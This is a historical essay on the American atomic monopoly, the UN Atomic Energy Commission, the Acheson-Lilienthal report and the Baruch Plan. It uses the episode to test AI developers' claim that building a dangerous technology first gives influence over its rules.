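# Did building the bomb first let the United States shape its control? The atomic monopoly, the Baruch Plan and AI developers' claims to influence

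## The claim that building first buys influence, and the four years that test it

The American atomic monopoly lasted from 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic device at the Trinity site in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. During that time, the American government proposed international control, the 1940s term for placing atomic materials, plants and weapons under an international body. Its main proposal, the Baruch Plan of June 1946, failed. The Soviet Union did not accept it, and both countries went on to build large arsenals.

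The episode bears on the argument, made by some AI developers and others, that being ahead of rivals in a dangerous technology will let the builder shape the rules.

### The argument and its second premise

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A rival will build the technology anyway.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a say over the rules for it.
3. So a careful actor should build it first.

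For the conclusion to follow from these two premises, the careful actor must also stay careful once it is ahead, and its entry into the race must not speed up everyone else by more than its good influence is worth. The second premise still matters most, because without it the argument becomes an ordinary case for self-defence. A government that expects a hostile neighbour to acquire a bomb has a reason to want one too, even if owning the first bomb gives it no say over anything.

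American officials relied on the first premise in public. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told the UN General Assembly (1946) that the United States had spent two billion dollars so that the nations fighting for freedom would not fall behind in the race for the atom. The premise was half right. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the period by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe written with AI in mind, notes that the bomb programme of Germany, the wartime rival, did not get far. The Soviet Union, however, did build a bomb.

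The second premise appears in private papers. The historian Barton Bernstein writes in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb* (1975) that Franklin Roosevelt, who authorised the bomb project, understood that the bomb could strengthen American power and influence the peace. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed the new president, Harry Truman, in April 1945. He wrote in the *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman* (1945) that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States could not hold it alone indefinitely. By June the two men were discussing what Moscow might concede in return for technical information, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. In July, Stimson asked in *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* how the head start in "X", his code for atomic energy, might be used to change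 the Soviet police state itself.

He gave up that hope within about two months. He concluded in his September *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that the United States could not use its possession of the bomb to change Russia from within. He now wanted to approach Moscow, after talks with Britain, about an agreement to limit the bomb's use in war. His deputy, Robert Patterson, endorsed the idea in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*. So one of the officials who had thought hardest about using the lead dropped the most ambitious version of the claim before negotiations began.

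### Leverage, and four ways to get it from a lead

Leverage is the ability to get another party to accept something it would otherwise refuse. Suppose Anna can afford a lawyer and her neighbour Ben cannot. If Anna warns Ben that she will sue if he puts a shed on her land, she is practising deterrence, which means using a threat to keep someone from acting. Ben complies by doing nothing, so nobody on the street can tell whether he ever planned a shed. If the shed is already up and Anna threatens to sue unless he pulls it down, she is practising compellence, which means using a threat to make someone act or give something up. Complying is harder for Ben this time because he has to act, at his own expense and in plain view, and he may wonder what Anna will demand next.

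Anna would also be using leverage if, instead of making a threat, she offered Ben the use of her driveway in exchange for removing the shed. But if Ben had planned to pull the shed down all along, she had no leverage over him, no matter how good her lawyer was.

A lead in a technology could produce leverage by four routes, the most obvious of which is threat. The holder of the only atomic bombs could make an explicit demand, or could sit down to negotiate and let the other side think about Hiroshima. International control would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, place plants and mines under outside authority, and stop a weapons project already under way. Securing these steps by threat would have taken compellence, which means forcing a state to change what it is doing, rather than deterrence alone.

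Trade is the route that Truman and Stimson discussed in June 1945. The leader gives up its lead, or the knowledge behind it, and the rival accepts rules in return. This works only if the rival values the offer more than its freedom of action and believes that the leader will deliver.

The leader can also draft the rules. Its experts know the technology best, so they write the first text and everyone else argues over amendments. The leader can do this without threatening or paying anyone. But the advantage is easy to overrate, since its main rival may never agree to obey the rules it writes.

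Lastly, the leader can deny rivals the means to catch up. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, tried to do this with uranium through the Combined Development Trust. The Trust controlled 97% of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and the shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project, as the historian Michael Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* Denial delays a rival without persuading it to accept any rules, so it gives the leader a say over those rules only if the leader offers supplies on conditions, or if the delay gives one of the other routes time to work.

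The routes can also conflict. A government cannot offer to trade information that it is keeping secret to hold a rival back, and once it has traded away its lead, it can no longer use that lead to threaten anyone.

### The four years in outline

Most of the dates below come from the chronology that Zaidi and Dafoe compiled.

- 16 July 1945: the Trinity test. Truman is about to meet Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, at the Potsdam Conference in Germany.
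- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan announces its surrender on 15 August. The Soviet Union speeds up its own bomb project.
- 15 November 1945: the American, British and Canadian leaders call for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.
- 16 to 26 December 1945: Byrnes meets Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, and Ernest Bevin, his British counterpart, in Moscow. They agree to sponsor the commission.
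- 24 January 1946: the UN General Assembly creates it.
- March 1946: Dean Acheson, Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, deliver an American plan for control. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, supplied much of its thinking. Truman picks Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate at the United Nations.
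- 14 June 1946: Baruch presents a revised plan. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answers with a proposal to ban the weapons first.
- 1 and 25 July 1946: the United States tests two more bombs, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, while the talks go on.
- 30 December 1946: the commission adopts a report based on Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Days earlier, the first Soviet reactor had achieved a chain reaction.
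- 1947 to 1949: debate continues without result.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. Truman announces the fact on 23 September.

Nobody in Washington knew in 1945 that the monopoly would last four years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists who ran American war research, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, put the American lead in production plants at three to ten years. Gordin found estimates running from two years to never. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets, working in complete secrecy, would probably need 15 to 20 years. He knew more of the secrets than anyone else, including the hold on uranium, yet his estimate was further off than those of several physicists who knew less. As late as September 1948 the CIA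 gave mid-1953 as the probable date of a first Soviet test. The spread of these guesses matters for all four routes because the value of a lead in a negotiation depends on how long each side expects it to last.

### The commission and the veto

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) began as an American, British and Canadian idea. On 15 November 1945 Truman read a joint declaration to reporters, with Prime Ministers Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King beside him. The three leaders acknowledged that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" on atomic weapons (transcript, Truman Library, 1945). The United States had one at the time, so they evidently meant that it could not last. They offered to exchange basic science at once with any country that would reciprocate, but they would share the details of industrial production, which overlapped heavily with bomb-making, only once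 enforceable safeguards existed.

Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow the following month. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda and then surprised him by agreeing to nearly everything, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Molotov insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Americans had wanted it to answer to the General Assembly, which decides by majority and where most members stood closer to Washington than to Moscow. On 23 December, Byrnes said he was prepared to have the commission report to the Council, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945). In the *Communiqué of Moscow Conference* (1945), the three foreign ministers published the full draft resolution and invited France, China and Canada to co-sponsor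 it.

That change mattered because of the veto. In 1946 the Security Council had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any of the five could defeat a Council decision by voting against it, except on procedural matters. The UNAEC had no such rule, and in November 1946 it voted ten to two to send the Council a report by the end of the year. A majority could therefore pass any proposal in the commission, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Council.

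The General Assembly passed the resolution on 24 January 1946, with 47 members in favour, none against and four not voting, by the count in the UN General Assembly's voting record (1946). It was the first resolution the Assembly ever adopted. Under its terms, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, the UNAEC had to make specific proposals:

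- for exchanging basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- for controlling atomic energy enough to ensure that countries used it only for peaceful purposes;
- for eliminating atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
- for safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that complied against those that cheated.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's work was to go in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. Every state on the Security Council had a seat on the commission, as did Canada even when it was not on the Council. In 1946 the commission had twelve members: the five permanent members of the Council, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland. The chair rotated, and Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, took it first, according to a 14 June cable from the Australian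 Delegation to the United Nations (1946).

All four tasks, and the sentence about stages, come almost word for word from the November declaration. Drafting first clearly worked, in the sense that the United Nations adopted American, British and Canadian wording. The resolution did leave out the declaration's suggested order for the stages, which put scientific exchange first and a survey of raw materials second. But the Soviet Union gave up very little by agreeing. The American representative told the Assembly's First Committee that the UNAEC could recommend measures but could not compel any state to act, and Molotov's amendment had placed its work under a body where Moscow held a veto.

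### Why the case favours the claim, and what would count as success

If a technical lead ever gives influence over rules, it should have done so during the American atomic monopoly. The United States had the only atomic bombs in existence and had just demonstrated their power by using two of them. Only one other state had both the motive and the resources to catch up soon, so American diplomats had a single party to win over. The United States also wanted rules, or at least offered them in public. Zaidi and Dafoe call the period a rare moment when influential people in the United States seriously considered giving up the monopoly. Few companies or countries that now hope to turn a technical lead into influence over rules can expect conditions as good in all these respects.

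It was not favourable in every respect, because the two countries had incompatible political systems and conflicting interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure of international control was overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. If so, the failure is good evidence against the claim that a large lead reliably brings influence, but weaker evidence about what a lead might do between rivals with fewer conflicts. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and advise studying how people made decisions more than the outcome itself. Their advice is a reason to examine threat, trade, drafting and denial separately.

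Success here means that the Soviet Union accepted rules it would have refused had the United States not been ahead. Winning the support of friendly governments does not count. Peter Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the December vote for the *New York Herald Tribune* as a triumph for the American plan. It was one by number of votes, but the ten governments in favour did not include the Soviet Union, which was building a rival bomb. Agreements that Moscow would have made anyway do not count either.

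Soviet acceptance of less than the full Baruch Plan, such as inspections or a limit on the Soviet programme, would meet the standard if the American lead had brought it about. Nobody can observe what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had the bomb, so the test has to rely on indirect evidence: whether and how Soviet positions changed after Hiroshima, and what Soviet officials said to one another about the reasons.

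## Using the monopoly as a threat

A threat can make a rival give something up only if the rival believes the other side is able and willing to carry it out. Willingness is doubtful when carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. The rival must also know what it has to do to avoid the damage, and expect that complying will end the matter.

Between 1945 and 1949 the American capability was real, but much smaller than anyone outside a few offices knew. The other three conditions were mostly missing. Historians have found no record of an American official telling Moscow to accept international control or face attack. The evidence on this route therefore comes from weaker attempts, proposals that Truman turned down, and the results of later threats by other nuclear-armed states.

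### London, September 1945

Five weeks after Hiroshima, Byrnes had a chance to see whether the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. The Council of Foreign Ministers, which the allies had set up to write the peace treaties, met in London from 11 September to 2 October (State Department, *First Session of the Council of Foreign Ministers*). After talking to Byrnes a week before it opened, Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes opposed any approach to the Russians about atomic energy and looked forward to having the bomb "in his pocket" at the conference.

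Byrnes's own account fits this. According to State Department minutes from October, he told colleagues that he had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman's message discuss international consultation, and that he agreed most closely with Groves. TIME's *International* reported that he also attacked loose talk of giving away the secret just before leaving.

Byrnes made no threat in London, though. Molotov brought up the bomb himself, asking at a reception whether Byrnes had one in his side pocket. Byrnes replied that Southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that if Molotov did not stop stalling he would pull out an atomic bomb and let him have it. The Soviets present laughed. At another party Molotov proposed a toast to the atomic bomb and falsely announced that the Soviet Union had it, following Stalin's line that the country must not look frightened.

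Molotov conceded almost nothing in the formal sessions. Byrnes wanted broader governments in Romania and Bulgaria before he would sign treaties with them, and Molotov refused. Molotov asked in turn for a Soviet trusteeship over part of Libya and a share in controlling occupied Japan. Even small points led to quarrels. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of the Fifteenth Meeting* record him objecting, on 21 September, that the conference had no Secretary, only a Senior Secretary. The next day he demanded that France and China drop out of the talks on the Balkan treaties, although he had agreed to their presence eleven days earlier. The conference never recovered and ended without an agreement.

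No one has traced any Soviet concession in London to the bomb. Byrnes made the next move by proposing the December meeting in Moscow, and he went there ready to bargain.

Molotov became more difficult in London even though he knew the United States had the bomb. That is fair evidence against the idea, attractive to many people, that a rival will become more reasonable simply because it knows who has the weapon. London was a poor test of an explicit threat, though, because Byrnes never said what would happen if Molotov held out.

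### How far did Washington practise "atomic diplomacy"?

In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), the historian Gar Alperovitz argued that hopes for the bomb shaped American policy towards the Soviet Union from the spring of 1945. In his account, Truman put off a confrontation over Eastern Europe until the bomb was ready, then used it on Japan, which was already close to surrender, largely to make Moscow more manageable.

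The historian Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, accepts much of this. He writes that, at least until the Soviet test, Washington used the weapons and the knowledge behind them to strengthen its position in the world. He also wrongly groups Bernstein with Alperovitz, as if both thought the bombings were meant to display American power instead of ending the war. Bernstein thought that Truman's advisers welcomed the likely effect on Moscow as a bonus but would have used the bomb against Japan even without it.

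Other historians doubt that there was much of a policy. Miscamble (2012), in *Byrnes, the Soviets, and the American Atomic Monopoly*, contrasts Americans' forceful purpose in building and using the bomb with the uncertainty, "and even confusion", that followed. On the most sceptical reading, atomic diplomacy amounted to a general feeling that the Soviets would respect the new weapon and behave accordingly. Gordin raises a different doubt, which Turchetti takes up, about whether American planners in 1945 thought of atomic weapons as special in the way later generations did.

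Much of this dispute concerns motives for bombing Japan, and it does not need to be settled to judge whether the bomb gave the United States leverage. Stimson's diary is good evidence that Byrnes hoped the bomb would help him, but nobody has produced good evidence that Byrnes or Truman tied it to a specific demand on the Soviet Union. Truman claimed years later that he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have looked for the ultimatum and not found one.

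If Alperovitz is right, Washington tried hard to use the bomb for pressure and gained very little, which is strong evidence against the claim that a lead brings influence through threats. The poor results are weaker evidence if, as his critics argue, Washington hardly tried, because a determined government might have achieved more.

### How many bombs there were

Even members of Congress did not know the size of the stockpile. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech, in which he said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

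The government kept the early figures secret until 1993, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released them, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). They appear in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). Gartner's rival series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, compiled for a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher figures.

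| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official series deserves more trust because it comes from the department that inherited the weapons programme's records. The choice of count matters little for 1946, the year of the Baruch Plan, because both put the US stockpile at about ten bombs.

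Most of these "bombs" were sets of parts. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* (Norris, Cochran and Arkin) describes shortages of explosive castings and of initiators, the components that start the chain reaction. The Mark III, the production version of the Nagasaki bomb, was too large and heavy, had a weak tail, and took a long time to assemble. On 3 April 1947, after Truman had been the only leader in the world with atomic weapons for twenty months, the new Atomic Energy Commission told him that the supply was very small, that no bomb was assembled, and that the military teams learning to assemble them had not finished their training. Schnabel (1996) writes in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1945-1947* that Truman was "obviously surprised and shocked".

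His war planners knew even less. In 1946 their first joint plan for answering a Soviet attack called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the country had nine at most. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed that large numbers would be available, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012). A year later, planners working on industrial mobilisation assumed that the United States would not use atomic weapons at all, as Schnabel recounts. By early 1949 the plan was called Trojan and required 133 bombs for 70 industrial centres. The stockpile reached that size in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

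Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds, so only the largest bombers could lift one, and a B-29 could carry only one at a time. B-29s could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States, so they would have needed bases in places such as Britain or Egypt. In mid-1948 the Air Force had only about thirty B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs. The 1946 planners expected to lose up to 35% of the attacking force.

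The Soviet army could meanwhile have taken most of Western Europe. Planners estimated that it had 113 divisions, plus 84 from its satellites, against 17 on the Western side. In April 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, warned Truman that the start of a war would be "almost universally unfavorable to us militarily". The Joint Chiefs' 1949 *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* assessed the planned attack on 70 Soviet targets. It concluded that the bombing would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight, according to Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*.

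Nine bombs could still have killed hundreds of thousands of people, and a rival who cannot count the other side's weapons may overestimate their number. But secrecy also kept American diplomats from knowing how hard they could safely push.

### Bikini and the bombers sent to Britain

The United States twice displayed its atomic power during a dispute with Moscow. The Navy organised the Bikini tests of July 1946 mainly to learn what atomic bombs do to ships, but the first took place less than three weeks after Baruch presented his plan. Washington invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones. The first bomb missed its aiming point by several hundred metres and sank five of the roughly ninety target ships. The second, which exploded under water, sank more and left many others badly contaminated.

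The tests did not help Baruch. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, commented that the first explosion had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. On 24 July, the day before the second test, Gromyko told the UNAEC that his government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. Washington had attached no demand to the explosions, so Moscow had nothing to comply with, even if it was frightened. The tests also used up two of the very few bombs in existence.

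The United States sent a more deliberate signal during the Berlin crisis. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes into the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Americans and British began supplying the city by air. In July Truman sent about sixty B-29s to bases in Britain. Newspapers noted that this was the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima. But these planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and the bombs stayed in the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Truman did not decide until September whether American forces could use atomic weapons in a war.

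Whether the B-29s worked depends on why Truman sent them. If he wanted them to end the blockade, they probably failed, because it lasted another ten months and the success of the airlift better explains why Stalin gave up in May 1949. If he wanted them to keep Soviet fighters from shooting down the transport planes, he got what he wanted, although Stalin may never have intended to shoot. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) classes the American signal in this crisis as deterrence and leaves it off its list of nuclear threats meant to make a rival act.

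The blockade also counts against the idea that the monopoly gave Washington general authority over Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, yet it started a confrontation with the only country that did, over a city where American soldiers were stationed.

### Ultimatums and preventive war

A few people outside government called for the ultimatum that officials never issued. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the years after Hiroshima that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority over atomic weapons, and should be willing to go to war if it refused. He expected Moscow to give way. In a 1959 BBC interview, he acknowledged that anyone making such a threat must be prepared to have their bluff called. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the American military commentator George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum on atomic control, followed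 by an air attack if the Soviets rejected it.

Serving officers who favoured striking first generally wanted instead to remove the Soviet capability by force, which did not require Stalin to sign anything. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country got far enough to be dangerous. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, taught that destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off was a form of defence. General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the atomic bombers, objected to the term "preventive war" because he said the country was already at war.

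A cautious version of the idea reached the White House. The board that evaluated the Bikini tests, led by the physicist Karl Compton, recommended that the United States revise its notion of aggression and be ready to attack before an enemy could do serious harm. Gentile writes that the Joint Chiefs bracketed these passages so that Truman would consider them carefully, and said the decision was political. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in a covering letter that the passages concerned a law making it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order an atomic strike to prevent or hinder an atomic attack.

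Truman did not adopt the policy. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against relying too heavily on the memoirs, because Truman was reading a later doctrine of deterrence back into years when his planners thought mainly about winning a war. But Truman's actions also suggest that he rejected preventive war, as does the Air Force chief of staff's decision in 1950 to dismiss Anderson for recommending it in an interview. That August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, had spoken of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". By then the Soviet Union had had its own bomb for a year.

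The United States held back for several reasons, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Many Americans believed that their country should never strike first, and Gentile thinks this made even the advocates cryptic about what they were proposing. The military case was also poor, because for most of the period the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and its European friends would have been invaded in response.

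Russell's ultimatum had another weakness that more bombs would not have fixed. Soviet leaders would have had to abandon the one programme that could protect them from the next ultimatum, in return for a promise from the government that had just threatened to destroy their cities.

### What later nuclear threats add

The United States never issued the ultimatum, so the nearest thing to a test of it is the record of other threats by nuclear-armed states. Political scientists have counted those threats in different ways and reached conflicting conclusions.

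Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) and Matthew Kroenig (2013) found that a nuclear advantage helps states prevail in crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found no such advantage in an article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), and a book chapter, *Standoffs* (2017). Downes and Glaser think both camps have mostly counted the wrong thing.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
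|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs of states in 36 crises with at least one nuclear-armed state | Prevailing in the crisis | States with a nuclear monopoly prevail more often; the advantage shrinks or disappears when both sides have the bomb |
| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises, both sides nuclear-armed | Prevailing in the crisis | The side with more weapons prevails more often |
| *Standoffs* | 210 demands backed by threats of force, 1918–2001 | The target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force | 20% success for nuclear-armed challengers, 32% for others |
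| Downes and Glaser | 10 demands backed by explicit or implied nuclear threats since 1945 | The target does what the nuclear threat demanded | 3 plausible successes |

The figures in *Standoffs* are even less encouraging for a state with a monopoly. Challengers with the bomb succeeded 16% of the time against targets without it, compared with 33% in all other cases. After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference in success between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. Their evidence suggests that the bomb adds little to a threat, but it doesn't establish that the bomb makes threats fail.

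Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig used a database of international crises, about 85% of which involve no coercive threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that this database lists the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing of Moscow. Studies of this kind also often count the 1991 Gulf War as a success. The coalition won, but it had to fight because Iraq had ignored its ultimatum.

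Nuclear-armed states might save their threats for harder disputes, which would lower their success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked this and found that nuclear challengers were less likely than others to make demands over territory or leadership, the issues that states usually care about most. In H-Diplo/ISSF *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley replied that a selection problem remains at an earlier point, because ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build the bomb, and they may face tougher opponents. He also questioned how Sechser and Fuhrmann decide which side in a crisis is the "challenger".

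These datasets contain little direct evidence about 1945 to 1949. Kroenig's sample excludes the atomic monopoly because it covers only cases in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The lists in *Standoffs* contain no threat by a nuclear-armed United States before 1961. Downes and Glaser identify ten nuclear threats, and the only one from the monopoly years is Truman's wartime warning to Japan after the bombing of Hiroshima.

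Their explanation of why that threat worked is still useful. Japan's leaders had not known about the bomb when they chose to keep fighting, so they had to revise their calculations suddenly. When states know about the weapon beforehand, those that fear it most tend to back away early, leaving the determined ones in the dispute. The Soviet Union was one of the determined states after August 1945. Its leaders knew what the bomb could do when they refused Byrnes in London and when they blockaded Berlin.

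Downes and Glaser know of no case in which a frightened rival, before anyone threatened it, conceded on a matter important enough to be worth a nuclear threat. Someone who believes in nuclear leverage could object that its best results are these early concessions and that they go unseen, but Downes and Glaser answer that concessions on such important matters would be easy to see. A target also does better to wait, since the threat may never come, and if it does, the target can usually still give in.

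In *Tempting Fate* (2019), Paul Avey uses case studies instead of statistics to examine why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. His cases include the Soviet Union during the American monopoly, as well as Iraq, Egypt and China. He argues that such states take the weapons seriously and limit their aims and methods so that, for the other side, using the bomb would not be worth the military and political drawbacks. The Berlin blockade fits this argument well, because Stalin put great pressure on the Western powers but left the decision to start shooting to them.

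A demand for international control would have been harder to enforce than most of the demands in these studies. In their 2013 article, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants by force, and when carrying out the threat would do it little harm. An army can seize a disputed province, but bombing could not produce the Soviet cooperation that the Baruch Plan depended on. Deterring an attack on Western Europe required only that Stalin keep his army where it was, while a control agreement would have needed Soviet compliance for years after signing. Washington would have had to make its threat believable again each time Soviet officials stalled.

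## The American offer and the vote at the United Nations

In 1946 the American government tried to get a control agreement by writing a plan, putting it before the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) and collecting votes for it. The plan had two versions, a technical report in March and Baruch's proposal in June.

In January, Byrnes asked a committee under Acheson, whose members included Bush, Conant and Groves, to prepare for the talks. Acheson thought they needed technical help, so they appointed five consultants, led by Lilienthal. He and two of the others had experience of running large organisations, and the remaining two were Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should carry out all the dangerous atomic work in the world.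 The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion, and stressed that it was not a statement of policy.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection on its own

The consultants started from the simplest way to control atomic energy, a promise by governments not to build bombs, checked by inspectors. They unanimously rejected it. Producing atomic power involves much of the same work as making bombs, including mining uranium and running similar plants. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and work out what each plant's owners meant to do with its product.

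The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, in a field where methods kept changing. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that was mostly policing and auditing. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* includes an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the rare form of uranium used in bombs from the common form, would need 300 inspectors. They would check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also expected fear to undermine the promises, because a government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

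Soviet delegates later objected to inspectors on some of the same grounds. But the consultants' remedy required an international body to own mines and run factories inside the Soviet Union, which was arguably more intrusive than inspection.

### What the Authority would own and run

The consultants wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and turning either into a weapon. The Authority would therefore own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and do all the mining and refining. It would build and run the plants that made bomb material, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives.

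Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually operate power stations on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants did not want an international monopoly of the whole field, which they thought would be hard to live under and might lose the system its support.

This division would make cheating easier to recognise. If governments had only promised not to make bombs, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have to find out where the ore was going. If only the Authority were allowed to mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that only raw materials would need large-scale inspection. Conant and Groves, who read a draft, feared that it played down inspection too much.

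A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants accepted that United Nations guards could offer little more than token resistance. They proposed a "strategic balance" instead, with plants and stockpiles spread among countries so that if one government seized its share, its rivals would still have similar facilities. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a country would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war, which would give the others time to prepare.

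The consultants were frank about why other governments might want this balance. The main bomb plants, at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and the laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States, so other countries could find security only by trusting American intentions or by building secret programmes. On paper, then, the plan offered Moscow valuable plants on Soviet soil that could make bomb material, but the Soviet government could control them only by breaking the treaty.

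### The hope placed in denatured fuel

Countries could safely run their own power stations only if the fuel was useless for bombs. The consultants hoped to ensure this by "denaturing" it, much as manufacturers denature industrial alcohol to make it unfit to drink. Denaturing the fuel meant mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which differs in weight but behaves the same way chemically. The mixture would still run a reactor, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to separate the isotopes, which ordinary chemistry cannot do.

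The consultants admitted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a government could remove the denaturant, though this would require complex plants and considerable skill. They guessed that a country that diverted the fuel from one large power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs. They also warned that new discoveries could make denatured material usable in weapons. TIME nevertheless called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and noted that only a handful of insiders knew how it worked.

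Twelve days after the report came out, the State Department released a clarification by a group of bomb project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that in some cases denaturing would not prevent a bomb but would make it much weaker. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had a plant, it might need only months, so other countries could not count on a year's warning unless they were reasonably sure that no such plant existed. The scientists still thought denaturing would probably help as part of the larger plan.

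Denaturing fissile material turned out to be less helpful than expected. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium makes it useless for a bomb, but a country with an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. Adding the isotope plutonium-240 to plutonium makes a bomb harder to design and less predictable, but does not rule one out. In 1962 the United States exploded a device containing what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium.

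This mistake did not wreck the negotiations, because Baruch never relied on denaturing and the commission's majority would have allowed it only if the process proved reliable. But it does bear on the value of drafting the rules, because the United States knew more about atomic energy than anyone else and kept much of that knowledge secret. Other governments therefore could not check an important technical claim in the American text. The consultants also could not fully explain why they wanted thorium kept out of national reactors, because it was still classified that reactors turn thorium into uranium-233, another possible bomb material.

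### The monopoly and the order of disclosure

The consultants assumed that the United States would lose its monopoly whatever it did. They expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and noted that Britain and Canada already shared some of the raw materials and theoretical knowledge. An agreement might end the monopoly somewhat sooner. Disclosing American theory might save a rival a year or so, or no time, but the rival would still need a large programme lasting many years.

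Physical plants would take longer to move than knowledge, so the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the agreement collapsed halfway through. The consultants took comfort in this and meant it to reassure American readers. Soviet officials could read the same passage in the published report, and it gave them a reason to worry about such a collapse.

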